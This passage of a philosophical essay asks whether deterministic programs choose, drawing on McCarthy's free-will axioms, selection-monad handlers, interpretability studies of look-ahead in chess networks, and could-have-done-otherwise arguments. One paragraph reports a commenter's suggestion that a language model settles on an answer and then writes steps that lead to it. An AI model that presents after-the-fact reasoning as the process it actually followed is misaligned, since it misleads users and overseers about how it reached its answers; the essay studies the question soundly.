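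Programmers can use this to replace part of a program by another with the same meaning, without checking every strategy again. Abadi and Plotkin give a list of equations for doing so. One of them lets us move a reward across a choice, so that c · (M or N) equals (c · M) or (c · N). Another is more interesting for our question:

if x ≥ y then x · M else y · M  =  (x · M) or (y · M)

On the left, the programmer has written a test and fixed the outcome, while on the right she has written a choice and left the comparison to the optimiser. Both have the same meaning in this semantics. So the word "or" alone can't distinguish a program that chooses from one that follows instructions, at least when both branches do the same thing for different rewards.

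The theorem also doesn't cover how a machine finds the best strategy. It relates two mathematical descriptions of the answer, and as we saw with binary search, a machine may have no realistic way to find that answer. Abadi and Plotkin suggest approximations, such as training a neural network to estimate the rewards and then adjusting the choice to increase the estimate, but they had explored these only informally.

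### A chooser written by the programmer

In *Handling the Selection Monad*, Plotkin and Xie (2025) address the problem that programmers seldom have access to optimal choices. Their language lets programmers write their own method of choosing as a separate piece of code called a handler. When the main program performs an operation such as "decide", the handler defines what happens.

Handlers already existed, and an ordinary one receives the rest of the computation as a function, k. If the handler calls k with the answer "true", the program continues as if "decide" had returned "true". A handler can also call k more than once. One example in the paper calls "decide" twice and returns "true" if both results are true. For this program, a handler that tries every answer produces the list true, false, false, false, much as "collect" does in the course notes.

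Plotkin and Xie give the handler a second function, l, which they call the choice continuation. It takes a possible answer and returns the loss that would follow from it. (They work with losses, which a chooser normally wants to keep small.) In their first example, the program sets a number i to 1 if the decision is "true" and to 2 if it is "false". It then records a loss of 2 × i, and returns the letter a or b. The handler does the following:

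1. It calls l with "true" and gets 2.
2. It calls l with "false" and gets 4.
3. It compares the two and calls k with "true", so the program returns a.

To answer the first call, the machine runs the rest of the program with "true" in place of the decision and adds up the losses. For the second call, it does the same with "false". So this machine works out what each answer would lead to before it continues with one.

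The programmer can replace this handler without changing the main program. The two-turn example from earlier would end with 5 under a handler that ignores l and always answers "left". A handler that treats the payments as rewards and picks the option with the larger value of l would end with 8. Plotkin and Xie call this kind of handler "greedy", but it isn't greedy in the sense we used above, because l includes what happens on later turns. Their language also has a construct for limiting how far ahead l reaches. If the programmer cuts l off after each payment, the handler goes left for the 5 and ends with 6.

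Other handlers don't compare options. One uses gradient descent to fit a straight line y = wx + b to some data. The program requests better values of w and b, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose both start at 0 and the first data point has x = 1 and y = 2, which gives a loss of 4. The handler calculates how fast the loss changes as w and b change, and moves each number by 0.01 times that rate in the direction that reduces the loss. Both become 0.04, and the loss falls to about 3.69. Setting both to 1 would have reduced it to 0, but the handler doesn't list possible pairs or search for the best one.

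A program can also have more than one chooser. Plotkin and Xie write a two-move game like the one in the previous section as a program that performs the operation "max" for one player's move and "min" for the other's, each with its own handler. We would naturally say the game has two players, although one machine runs both handlers and one programmer may have written them.

### Who chooses at a choice point?

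Neither Abadi and Plotkin nor Plotkin and Xie discuss who makes these choices, and they make no claim about free choice. Both papers are about what programs mean and how to reason about them, so any answer to the question of who chooses is an inference from how the languages work.

The main program is a poor candidate on its own. It supplies the options and the payoffs, but the two-turn example ends with 5, 6 or 8 depending on the handler, even though the program's text stays the same. The runtime system, the software that carries out the program's instructions, doesn't seem much better. It runs whichever branch comes next, and does the same for a conditional that leaves no options open.

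There is a stronger case that the programmer makes the choice. She wrote the options and decided what would count as a reward, and in Plotkin and Xie's language she may have written the chooser too. In an example as small as ours, she could work out the result d by hand and know in advance what the machine will return. The case is much weaker for binary search. Someone who wrote that program last year chose a method for choosing positions, but she did not choose to look in the eighth position of a list she has never seen. Similarly, a chess programmer chooses a method of play without choosing each move.

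The optimiser, or the handler that does its job, takes in the scores and returns an option, which may change if the scores change. But the handler gets those scores from the main program, because l is the rest of that program with a possible answer filled in. Together, the two do what the searching game program does when it lists its moves and scores them. Programmers keep them separate so that they can change one without rewriting the other, and we have no more reason to call one of them the chooser than to say that the game program's list of moves or its scoring formula played A by itself.

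If anything in the machine chooses, then, it is most plausibly the main program and its handler running together. Even this depends on whether options are compared while the program runs. All the rewards in the two-turn example are known in advance, so a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, could find the best strategy before the program runs and produce code that just returns d and a reward of 8. That code would give exactly the result the optimising semantics requires, but like the lookup table, it would compare no options when it ran.

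## Comparing consequences as the mark of choosing

For McCarthy, whether a program chooses depends on whether it compares its options when it runs. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* divides deciding into two parts. One works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action with the preferred outcome and performs it. McCarthy calls this "simple deterministic free will" when the whole process is deterministic. He suggests that readers whose philosophy forbids them to call it real free will can call it imitation free will.

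### Greedy John

McCarthy states the idea in situation calculus, a logical language for describing what actions lead to. He needs three terms:

- Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if someone does action a in situation s.
- Prefers(actor, s₁, s₂) is true when the actor prefers situation s₁ to situation s₂.
- Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) is whichever of the actions a₁ and a₂ the actor picks in situation s.

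Two axioms connect them. In slightly simplified notation, they are

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)) then a₁ else a₂

The actor performs the action that Choose returns. Choose returns the first action if the actor prefers its outcome to that of the second. Otherwise, including when the actor prefers neither outcome, it returns the second.

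In McCarthy's example, greedy John always prefers the situation in which he is richer. Action A1 would leave him with 2 million dollars and action A2 with 1 million. He prefers the first outcome, so Choose returns A1, and it follows that John does A1.

A conditional doesn't have to compute what its branches would produce. But the condition in the second axiom depends on both results, so a machine that follows the axiom step by step has to obtain both before it can pick.

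These results need not be accurate. McCarthy says that they are simplified situations that the agent uses for making decisions, rather than full states of the world. If John's bank has collapsed and A1 will leave him with nothing, he still chose A1 by comparing the results he expected. McCarthy considers finding the right kind of simplified situation part of the problem of building human-level AI.

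An actor can also compare situations by the choices they leave open. McCarthy counts one situation as at least as free as another if every outcome that a single action could bring about in the second could also be brought about by a single action in the first. For example, someone might drive to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to. People sometimes prefer to have fewer choices, as when they deliberately make it impossible to turn back, but McCarthy found the conditions for this too difficult to formalise.

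### Two futures on paper, one in the world

Result gives a next situation for every action but doesn't determine which action takes place, so McCarthy calls it a nondeterministic theory, in which time branches. The axioms for Choose and Occurs then determine which branch the actor takes. John's theory contains one future with 2 million dollars and another with 1 million, although only one of them will happen. He calculates the other as part of choosing, and he rejects A2 because he has worked out where it leads.

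A planning program has to work like this even if its world is deterministic. *Possibility and Could-ness*, a LessWrong post, explains that a simple planning algorithm must begin by labelling its basic actions as reachable, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. To delete every action except the one the program will eventually take, we would first have to do its planning.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher makes the same point with a virtual world in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). The program that runs this world fixes everything that will happen in it. An agent in the world could move one way and get some fruit, or the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case and goes for the fruit. Drescher thinks choosing consists of this computation. He says that objecting that no choice occurs because the outcome was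 already determined is like objecting that nobody really adds up a list of numbers because the total was already determined.

The analogy shows that the comparison really happens, but it supports a conclusion about choice only if choosing, like adding, is a computation. An incompatibilist can agree that the machine compares the fruit with the cliff but reply that choosing, unlike adding, requires more than one possible result. Drescher also acknowledges that his argument is intuitive and that he has no precise theory of what "would be the case if" an agent acted differently.

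### Choice machines and lists of rules

In an interview with Reason, Dennett credits Drescher with the distinction between "choice machines" and "situation-action machines". A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to someone who looks up each important decision on a list in their wallet and does what it says without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would happen under each option and chooses by how much it values each outcome. McCarthy says that his concept of simple free will corresponds approximately to a choice machine.

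Our lookup-table program is a situation-action machine, so by McCarthy's definition it has no free will. The searching program has free will by the same definition, although both programs make the same moves. Free will in his sense therefore depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour.

This conclusion follows if we accept the definition, but a critic who thinks that good play is enough for choosing needs a reason to care about how a program is structured. One reason is that a new scoring formula changes the searching program's moves but not the table, so the two programs match only while the goal stays the same as when the programmer made the table. This difference matters to McCarthy as an engineer because he expects robots to need to reason about their choices once they get beyond what situation-action rules can achieve.

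McCarthy's criterion also implies, surprisingly, that some very simple devices choose. An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room is below 20 degrees. Another could predict that in ten minutes the room will be at 20.5 degrees with the heating on and 18.5 with it off, compare how far each is from 20, and turn the heating on. By McCarthy's criterion, only the second thermostat chooses. He would probably accept this, because he rejects Dennett's view that free will requires complexity and says that the theory of greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can be. Anyone who finds it absurd that the second thermostat chooses will think that comparing consequences is not sufficient for choice, even if it is necessary. List reaches the opposite conclusion about chess computers, which are far more complicated.

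### Six baffles

McCarthy thinks that almost no animal behaviour involves free will in his sense, but that experiments could test this. He proposes one in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle anew each time, and the ape can see the whole apparatus.

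McCarthy points out that with one baffle, the ape might just learn which lever position goes with which setting. He therefore suggests six baffles with two settings each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The ape trains on 32 of them. If it then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, he thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape can predict the successive bounces.

This would rule out luck, because the chance of guessing 32 settings correctly is about one in 4.3 billion. It would also rule out a memorised list, which could contain only the 32 training settings. But it would not rule out every shortcut. Suppose each baffle either reverses the prize's direction or leaves it unchanged. The prize then ends up on the side it started from if an even number of baffles reverse it, and on the other side if the number is odd. An ape that learned to count the reversing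 baffles could win every time without imagining the bounces. Even an ape that did follow the bounces could win without comparing two consequences. It would need to predict the result of pushing the lever only one way, since if pushing left would fail, pushing right must work.

McCarthy proposed looking inside the frog instead. He imagined a brain area that responds to the taste of each kind of fly and responds in the same way, but more weakly, when the frog only sees the fly. If a frog facing two flies showed the two taste responses one after the other and then consistently chose by taste, McCarthy would give up his view that frogs don't compare. He did not test this on a frog, but researchers can now do something similar with neural networks. They can also change the internal signal and see whether the action changes.

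### Grandmaster chess without search

McCarthy also conjectured that successful chess programs must have at least his simple kind of free will. At the time, every program that played the full game looked ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks that play chess without an explicit search.

The researchers took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a very strong searching program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish took up to 50 milliseconds for each of about 15.3 billion position-move pairs. The largest network, with 270 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict these estimates. It was rated 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of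 the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have been simply looking them up.

Ruoss and colleagues built three kinds of player, and McCarthy's criterion applies differently to each:

| What the network predicts | How the player picks a move | Puzzles solved by a small version |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning after a given move | Scores every legal move and takes the highest | 83.3% |
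| The chance of winning from a given position | Makes each legal move on a copy of the board and takes the one that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% |
| Stockfish's best move | Takes the move with the highest probability | 65.7% |

The second player matches the axioms for greedy John most closely. It produces the result of each action and compares the results, although it looks only one move ahead. The first, which is the kind that reached 2895, never constructs the resulting positions, but it does compare predictions of how the game will end after each move. It therefore isn't a clear counterexample to McCarthy's conjecture. The third compares only how likely each move is to be the one Stockfish would make. (The gaps in the last column don't show that comparing consequences makes a player stronger, because Ruoss and colleagues attribute them largely to differences in the training data.)

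McCarthy's paper includes a version of his theory that would cover the third player by replacing preferences between results with preferences between actions. He doubted this version because he couldn't see how to represent everyday preferences between actions except as preferences between the situations they lead to. If we accept it, any network that scores each move and picks the highest will qualify, but if we don't, we have to find out whether the network works out consequences internally.

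### Looking for the future inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with search. They removed the search and studied the network that suggests moves. Given a position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers. Without search, it is still rated above 2600 on Lichess.

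The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting moves by both sides. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent h4 before it recommends the knight move.

Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so this can be tested. The researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution works less well. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this lowered the probability the network gave the right move. Copying the numbers for the square of the third move in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the right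 move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Apart from this square, the square of the first move and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

They also found a component that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple model, called a probe, to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. It found the right target square 92% of the time, against 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

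A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the interventions show that information about the third move affects Leela's choice of the first. However, the experiments did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. It might examine only one promising line, like the ape that follows the bounces for one position of the lever.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave about even odds to two first moves, each with its own continuation. Disrupting the square of the first move in one line consistently made the network favour the other line, and disrupting the square of the third move often did the same. The network seems to use information about how both lines continue. It may evaluate the lines separately and compare them only when it turns its scores into probabilities.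 That would still be enough for McCarthy, because his axioms also keep the two results apart until Prefers compares them.

Cruz found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. Disrupting the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, even though a probe could find some information about those replies. This would be odd for a textbook search, which has to compute the reply before it can compute what follows. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the network really plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching, but his results make it hard to describe the network as a compact table of positions and moves.

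### When the network finds the move and plays another

McCarthy's first axiom requires the actor to do what the comparison favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network often fails to do this. They applied its final, move-selecting stage to the numbers in earlier layers to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with another.

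They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. They still found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Leela also has a part that estimates who will win from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network picked. If we treat this rating as the network's preference, the network prefers one move and plays another. However, the researchers obtained the ratings by giving the network each resulting position separately, and the network does not make that comparison when it picks a move in a single pass.

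The researchers suggest that training gave the later layers a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. So the preference for safety seems to cause many of the failures, although the researchers don't know exactly how the network implements it, and they ran these causal tests on only one network.

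These results weaken the inference that a network that looks ahead also chooses by looking ahead. A network can contain the process McCarthy describes while something closer to a habit determines the move. McCarthy's criterion doesn't settle how to classify a network that does both. We could say that the network chooses only in the puzzles where look-ahead determines the move. We could also say that safety and look-ahead both contribute to a single ranking of moves, but that uses the wider version of the theory, which McCarthy doubted.

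### A rhyme settled before the line

Language models, which write text one piece at a time, raise a similar question about when a decision happens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Anthropic explains in its summary, this line had to both rhyme and make sense.

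The researchers found that a component for words rhyming with "it" was already active at the beginning of the line, which suggests that the model did not write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed this component. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", the next most favoured word.

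This is good evidence that the model represented a word and an alternative to it before writing the line. It is weaker evidence that the model compared consequences. The model may have ranked "rabbit" above "habit" by how well each fitted the rhyme and the subject, without computing what line either would lead to. To show that it met McCarthy's criterion, we would need evidence that something about those possible lines affected the ranking.

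A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about this research, saw the same pattern in one of its arithmetic examples. The commenter suggested that the model first settles on the number its calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it. If so, the model did not compare the possible answers in its written steps. The same could be true of a model that writes out the advantages and disadvantages of two plans before recommending one. We could test this by altering the written comparison and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If it never does, either the model made the comparison that affected its recommendation earlier, inside the network, or it made no such comparison.

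The comment concerns one example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A misleading explanation also wouldn't by itself show that the model made no choice. McCarthy treats having a choice and being able to report on it as separate abilities, and his criterion applies only to the first.

### Habits and stored comparisons

People also act without comparing anything, as far as they can tell. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, a philosophical essay, gives the example of someone who notices that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. The running has a purpose, and there are good reasons for it, but the runner may not be aware of them as reasons, which leaves open whether she chose to run.

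On McCarthy's account, a person chooses to run only if some process in her, conscious or not, compares running with not running. He accepts that much of what people do fails this test, and says that comparing is too slow for many situations. The blink reflex is useful but involves no choice, while a person does make a choice when deciding whether to push through bushes where a branch might hit her in the eye. Blum and Blum are stricter. The "Conscious Turing Machine" they describe makes some decisions consciously and others unconsciously, and can rightly claim free will only while it is consciously evaluating several options.

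Both views imply that an expert chess player who instantly makes the right recapture chooses less than a beginner who works it out. This sounds wrong, perhaps because the expert would stop and think if something looked unusual, just as the runner would slow down if she saw that it was the wrong bus. We could weaken the criterion to require only that the agent be ready to compare consequences when there is a reason to. A program that used a table for familiar positions and searched in all others would meet this weaker criterion, even on moves it took from the table, while the pure table program would still fail it. The weaker criterion fits ordinary speech better, but it is harder to apply because it depends on what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen.

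The moves in the table did, however, come from an earlier comparison. Suppose a commuter compares the train and the bus on Sunday and decides to take the train all week. On Wednesday, she goes to the station without thinking about it. We would naturally say that she chose on Sunday and is now carrying out her choice. The table program may also be carrying out an earlier choice, but that choice would be the searching program's, since the searching program made the comparison. A program that searched, saved its own results and used them later would be more like the commuter.

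The networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues fit this description less easily. Stockfish's estimates would have taken one machine about 8,864 days to compute, and training condensed them into the networks. But in a position that Stockfish never examined, the networks have no earlier comparison to carry out, so they have to produce new scores, even if they learned how from a program that searches.

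Condensing the comparisons also lost information. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. As a result, their player sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any, and could end up drawing or losing. To remedy this, they had Stockfish pick the move when the five best options all scored above 99% and Stockfish had confirmed those scores.

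## Whether a deterministic machine could have acted otherwise

A program can compare two moves thoroughly and still, an incompatibilist will say, have no choice between them, because its state had already fixed which move would come out on top. Set out premise by premise, the argument is:

1. A system makes a choice only if it could have taken one of its other options.
2. A deterministic program in a given state can do only one thing.
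3. Therefore, a deterministic program never makes a choice.

Some compatibilists reject the first premise, as Dennett did in discussing Luther. We grant it here and look at the replies to the second.

The second premise is that the program's state and code together rule out every move except A. This is a stronger claim than that it was true all along that the program would play A. Philosophers treat the existence of truths about our future actions as a separate problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* reports almost universal agreement that such truths are compatible with free will.

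If "can" means "is consistent with the program's exact state and code", the premise is true. But the conclusion follows only if "could" has the same sense in the first premise. Someone who thinks the program chooses therefore has to find a sense in which it could have played B and show that this sense is the one that matters for choosing.

In one sense, a machine could have acted otherwise if the rules permitted another move. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2005) uses this sense to conclude that a deterministic chess program has free will because it has options. But legal moves depend only on the rules and the position, so a player who has fainted at the board has the same legal moves as one who is awake.

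### Cutting the wires

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a sense of "can" that a robot could use when deciding what to do. They model the world as a system of connected automata. To find out what one automaton can do, they imagine disconnecting its output wires and sending signals along them from outside instead. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would eventually produce it, regardless of which signals the automaton would actually have sent.

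Their example has three automata. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for their states, and s₁ and s₃ for the signals that automata 1 and 3 send to automaton 2. Leaving out a signal that never changes, the rules are

a₁(t + 1) = a₁(t) + 1

a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2 × s₃(t)

a₃(t + 1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, and otherwise a₃(t) + 1

s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, and otherwise 1

s₃(t) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, and otherwise 1

All three start in state 0, and the system then runs as follows:

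| Time | a₁ | s₁ | a₃ | s₃ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Automaton 2 goes from 0 straight to 2 and keeps climbing, so it is never in state 1. If we cut the wire from automaton 1 and send a 1 along it at time 0 instead of a 2, automaton 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't, as McCarthy (2000) adds in a later version of the example.

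If we cut the wire from automaton 3 instead, automaton 1 is still connected and sends its 2 at time 0. Whatever we send along the cut wire, automaton 2 will be in state 2 or higher at time 1, and it can never come down again. Automaton 3 therefore can't put automaton 2 in state 1. (McCarthy's note on this case says that automaton 1's signal puts automaton 2 in state 1, but by his equations it is state 2.)

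Automata 1 and 3 differ in what they can do, and this difference doesn't come from our ignorance, because we know every state and every rule and can calculate the system's whole future. The same test shows that our game program could have played B. If we cut the line that carries its move to the board and send "B" along it, the program's piece makes move B.

The test is very easy to pass. Even Automaton 1 passes, though it only counts upwards, sending a 2 at the start and a 1 from then on. The lookup-table program passes as easily as the searching one, because the result doesn't depend on how a program produces its outputs. A car would pass too, since we could disconnect its controls and send it to many different places by feeding signals to its wheels, yet McCarthy himself says that a car has no free will. The automaton sense of "can" covers only which alternatives there are, so he also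 needs the comparison of consequences.

### Where to make the cut

What a person or program could have done depends on where we make the cut, and there are many places to make it. McCarthy and Hayes start with a person's joints. If we can move them as we like, we can find out whether he fits through a certain hole, but by this test he can also jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we instead cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he can't jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

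To get closer to ordinary speech, they imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge. If the organ is treated as separate from the rest of the brain, a person can't dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, although he could dial the digits if someone read them out. This division still doesn't explain why someone says "I can't go without saying goodbye" to mean that doing so would hurt a child's feelings.

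We can do the same with the searching program, which can play only A if we make no cut. If we cut the line to the screen, it can display anything, including an illegal move. If we cut where it passes on its selection from the list of legal moves, it can play only A or B. If we cut further back, where the scores reach the comparison, it can still play B, but only if B scores higher than A.

McCarthy and Hayes saw that if we keep narrowing the sense of "can", we reach one in which people can do only what they actually do. They considered that sense superfluous and advised against looking for a single best sense of the word. An incompatibilist will answer that the narrowest sense is the one that matters. But, as we saw with planning programs, an agent that is still deciding can't use that sense, because it hasn't yet worked out which action it will take.

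What an automaton can do also depends on what counts as one automaton. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching people meeting in a room. One Martian divides the scene into persons, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, so they would disagree about who can do what. The first can argue that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, and that each head will leave with its body when the meeting ends.

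McCarthy and Hayes support this with a counting argument. Any automaton with k states can be written as two smaller ones by placing its states in a grid with at least k cells, where the rows are the states of one part and the columns are the states of the other. There are a huge number of ways to do this, and in nearly all of them the two parts have to exchange many different signals. Few automata can be divided so that the parts exchange only a few, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of these could also be divided that way along quite different lines. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things is almost certainly objective, though they don't work out the numbers. The argument is stronger for the boundary between two people, who exchange little compared with what goes on inside each, than for a cut inside one person's brain or between two steps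 of a program.

### Reachable, if wanted

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a planner that works forwards from its starting point and keeps a collection of the states it knows how to reach. If it finds a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection, even though nobody has made the trip. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains do something similar, and that "I could get there" is what it feels like to have marked a state as reachable.

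A planner can also mark states as impossible. Yudkowsky's example is a board with 24 free squares that we want to cover with 12 dominoes. If we colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, each domino must cover one of each. A board with 13 squares of one colour and 11 of the other is therefore impossible to cover, and the planner can discard it without trying any arrangements. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear the world is deterministic, they mark every action except one as impossible in the same way. But a planner can't use determinism to work out which actions to discard, as it can use the colouring to discard boards.

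Yudkowsky argues that someone standing at the edge of a cliff could jump off, in the sense that she would if she wanted to. He thinks this can be true even when her brain will never produce that decision, which makes it physically impossible that she will jump. He distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time," which doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

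On this reading, the searching program could have played B, since it marked B as available and worked out where it led. The table program marks no moves as available, so it has no alternatives on this reading, which fits McCarthy's view of lookup tables. But a program can mark an option as available when it isn't. If a flood closed the ring road ten minutes ago, a route planner with an old map will still treat the road as reachable. McCarthy distinguishes the set of things an agent can achieve from what the agent knows about that set. For example, he might know that he could give checkmate in three moves because the newspaper's chess column said so, without being able to find the moves.

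The phrase "if she wanted to" causes a different problem. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, considers an agent so obsessed that he could never try to do anything except one particular action. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried to do something else, yet most of us would say that he can't do otherwise. List also adapts a logical test from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose an agent doesn't try to do something, and can't do it unless he tries. It follows that he can't do it. But it doesn't follow that he would fail if he tried, so "he can" and "he would if he tried" must mean different things.

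The woman on the cliff seems uncomfortably like the man with the obsession, since neither will ever want to do otherwise. But she would jump if there were a fire behind her and deep water below, whereas he would do the same thing whatever the consequences. The searching program resembles her, because it would have played B if B had scored 9. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it again relies on what would happen in other circumstances, and an incompatibilist wants to know what could have happened in the actual ones.

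### Another player in the same seat

We could also keep the circumstances the same and replace the chooser. This reply came up earlier, along with the view that a chooser is anything that turns information into action. On that view, the program could have played B because a different chooser in its place would have done so.

McCarthy and Hayes give a precise version of this idea for systems that receive signals from outside. Suppose a robot is in a locked room with two buttons and a lamp, and can press only one button, once. The left button opens the door when the lamp is green, and the right button opens it when the lamp is red. In one of their senses of "can", the robot can open the door only if some fixed sequence of presses would work whatever the lamp does, and here there is no such sequence. In their other sense, the robot can open the door if some automaton put in its place would do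 so for either colour. An automaton that watched the lamp would succeed, so our robot can open the door even if it ignores the lamp, provided that the lamp's signal reaches it. McCarthy and Hayes admit that it is counterintuitive for ability to depend on an agent's position rather than on what the agent is like.

The difficulty is that this also applies to things that obviously don't choose. A goat in the rolling stone's place would have turned left, but this doesn't show that the stone could have. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar complaint using Mars as the example. Someone who knows no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning some, he could still say that Mars could be somewhere else if it wanted to be, but this only means that it could be somewhere else if it were different.

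To avoid this, we could require the substitute to be very similar to the original. Another commenter observed that a person who would have acted differently might differ from the actual person by a single neuron, or by having ten billion of the brain's hundred trillion connections over 12% stronger. Changing one number in our program's scoring formula gives a much closer substitute than replacing the stone with a goat. But a stone with a small chip out of it might also have rolled left, so requiring similarity makes the substitution less arbitrary but doesn't distinguish choosers from stones.

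### The missed putt

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who’s Still Afraid of Determinism?*, allow small changes anywhere in the situation. They begin with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might have been. In their simplest version, a world is a function that assigns each point in space at each moment a 1 if there is matter there and a 0 if there isn't. Something could have happened if it does happen in at least one world in a set X. They leave us to choose an X that suits the sentence in question.

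Taylor and Dennett apply this to a remark by the philosopher John Austin, who missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it under "conditions as they precisely were". They agree that the set of worlds X should be narrow. If we include worlds in which a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, he could have holed almost any putt. But they see no good reason to include only worlds that exactly match ours up to the moment of the putt. Austin said that "further experiments" might confirm that he could have holed it. Such an experiment can only be another putt under similar conditions, since nobody can repeat the first one exactly. If exact repetition were the test, we would have no evidence about what any golfer can do.

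Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes Taylor and Dennett's example of a chess computer that uses a random-number generator at various choice points. The generator is a deterministic program that produces the same digits each time the computer restarts. The computer may play a long and varied series of games, but after a restart it will play the same series again. If we hold everything fixed, it could never have played any other game.

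We can apply their method to our own program. Suppose that a third move, C, also scores 7, and that the program uses such a generator to break the tie between A and C. It plays A, but it would have played C if it had drawn one more number earlier in the day. There is therefore a nearby world in which it plays C, so it could have played C. No change to the generator would make it play B, which scores 3. That would require changing the position or the scoring formula, so whether the program could have played B depends on whether X includes worlds with such changes.

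If X is narrow, we get the odd result that the program could have played only the moves it had no reason to reject. If we widen X until it includes B, we need to explain why we stopped there. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List says that one might find Taylor and Dennett's approach "somewhat ad hoc", and Taylor and Dennett concede that logic alone can't tell us which worlds to include. List's example of a pianist shows that the choice of worlds can matter. She normally plays a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She could have played it well if X includes her practice sessions, but not if X includes only auditions. List uses the case to argue against the related view that being able to do something means having a general disposition to do it.

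Information Philosopher objects that, in a deterministic world, "I could have done otherwise" means that I could have done otherwise if the past had been slightly different. Taylor and Dennett would largely agree, since they see no reason to insist on an identical past. But an incompatibilist wants to know what the program could have done given its actual past, and will feel that Taylor and Dennett have answered a different question.

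### Four states, two levels

*Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya and Gebharter, 2024) states the requirement of alternative possibilities in terms of possible worlds. An agent has alternatives if she does the action in one accessible world and doesn't do it in another. The disagreement is about which worlds are accessible. Taylor and Dennett hold that this depends on the context, whereas List has a general rule.

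List's rule depends on the fact that we can describe the same system in more or less detail. We can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without giving the position of any molecule, and very many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature and pressure. Similarly, List thinks, many physical states of a brain or a computer correspond to a single state at the level of beliefs and goals, which he calls an agential state.

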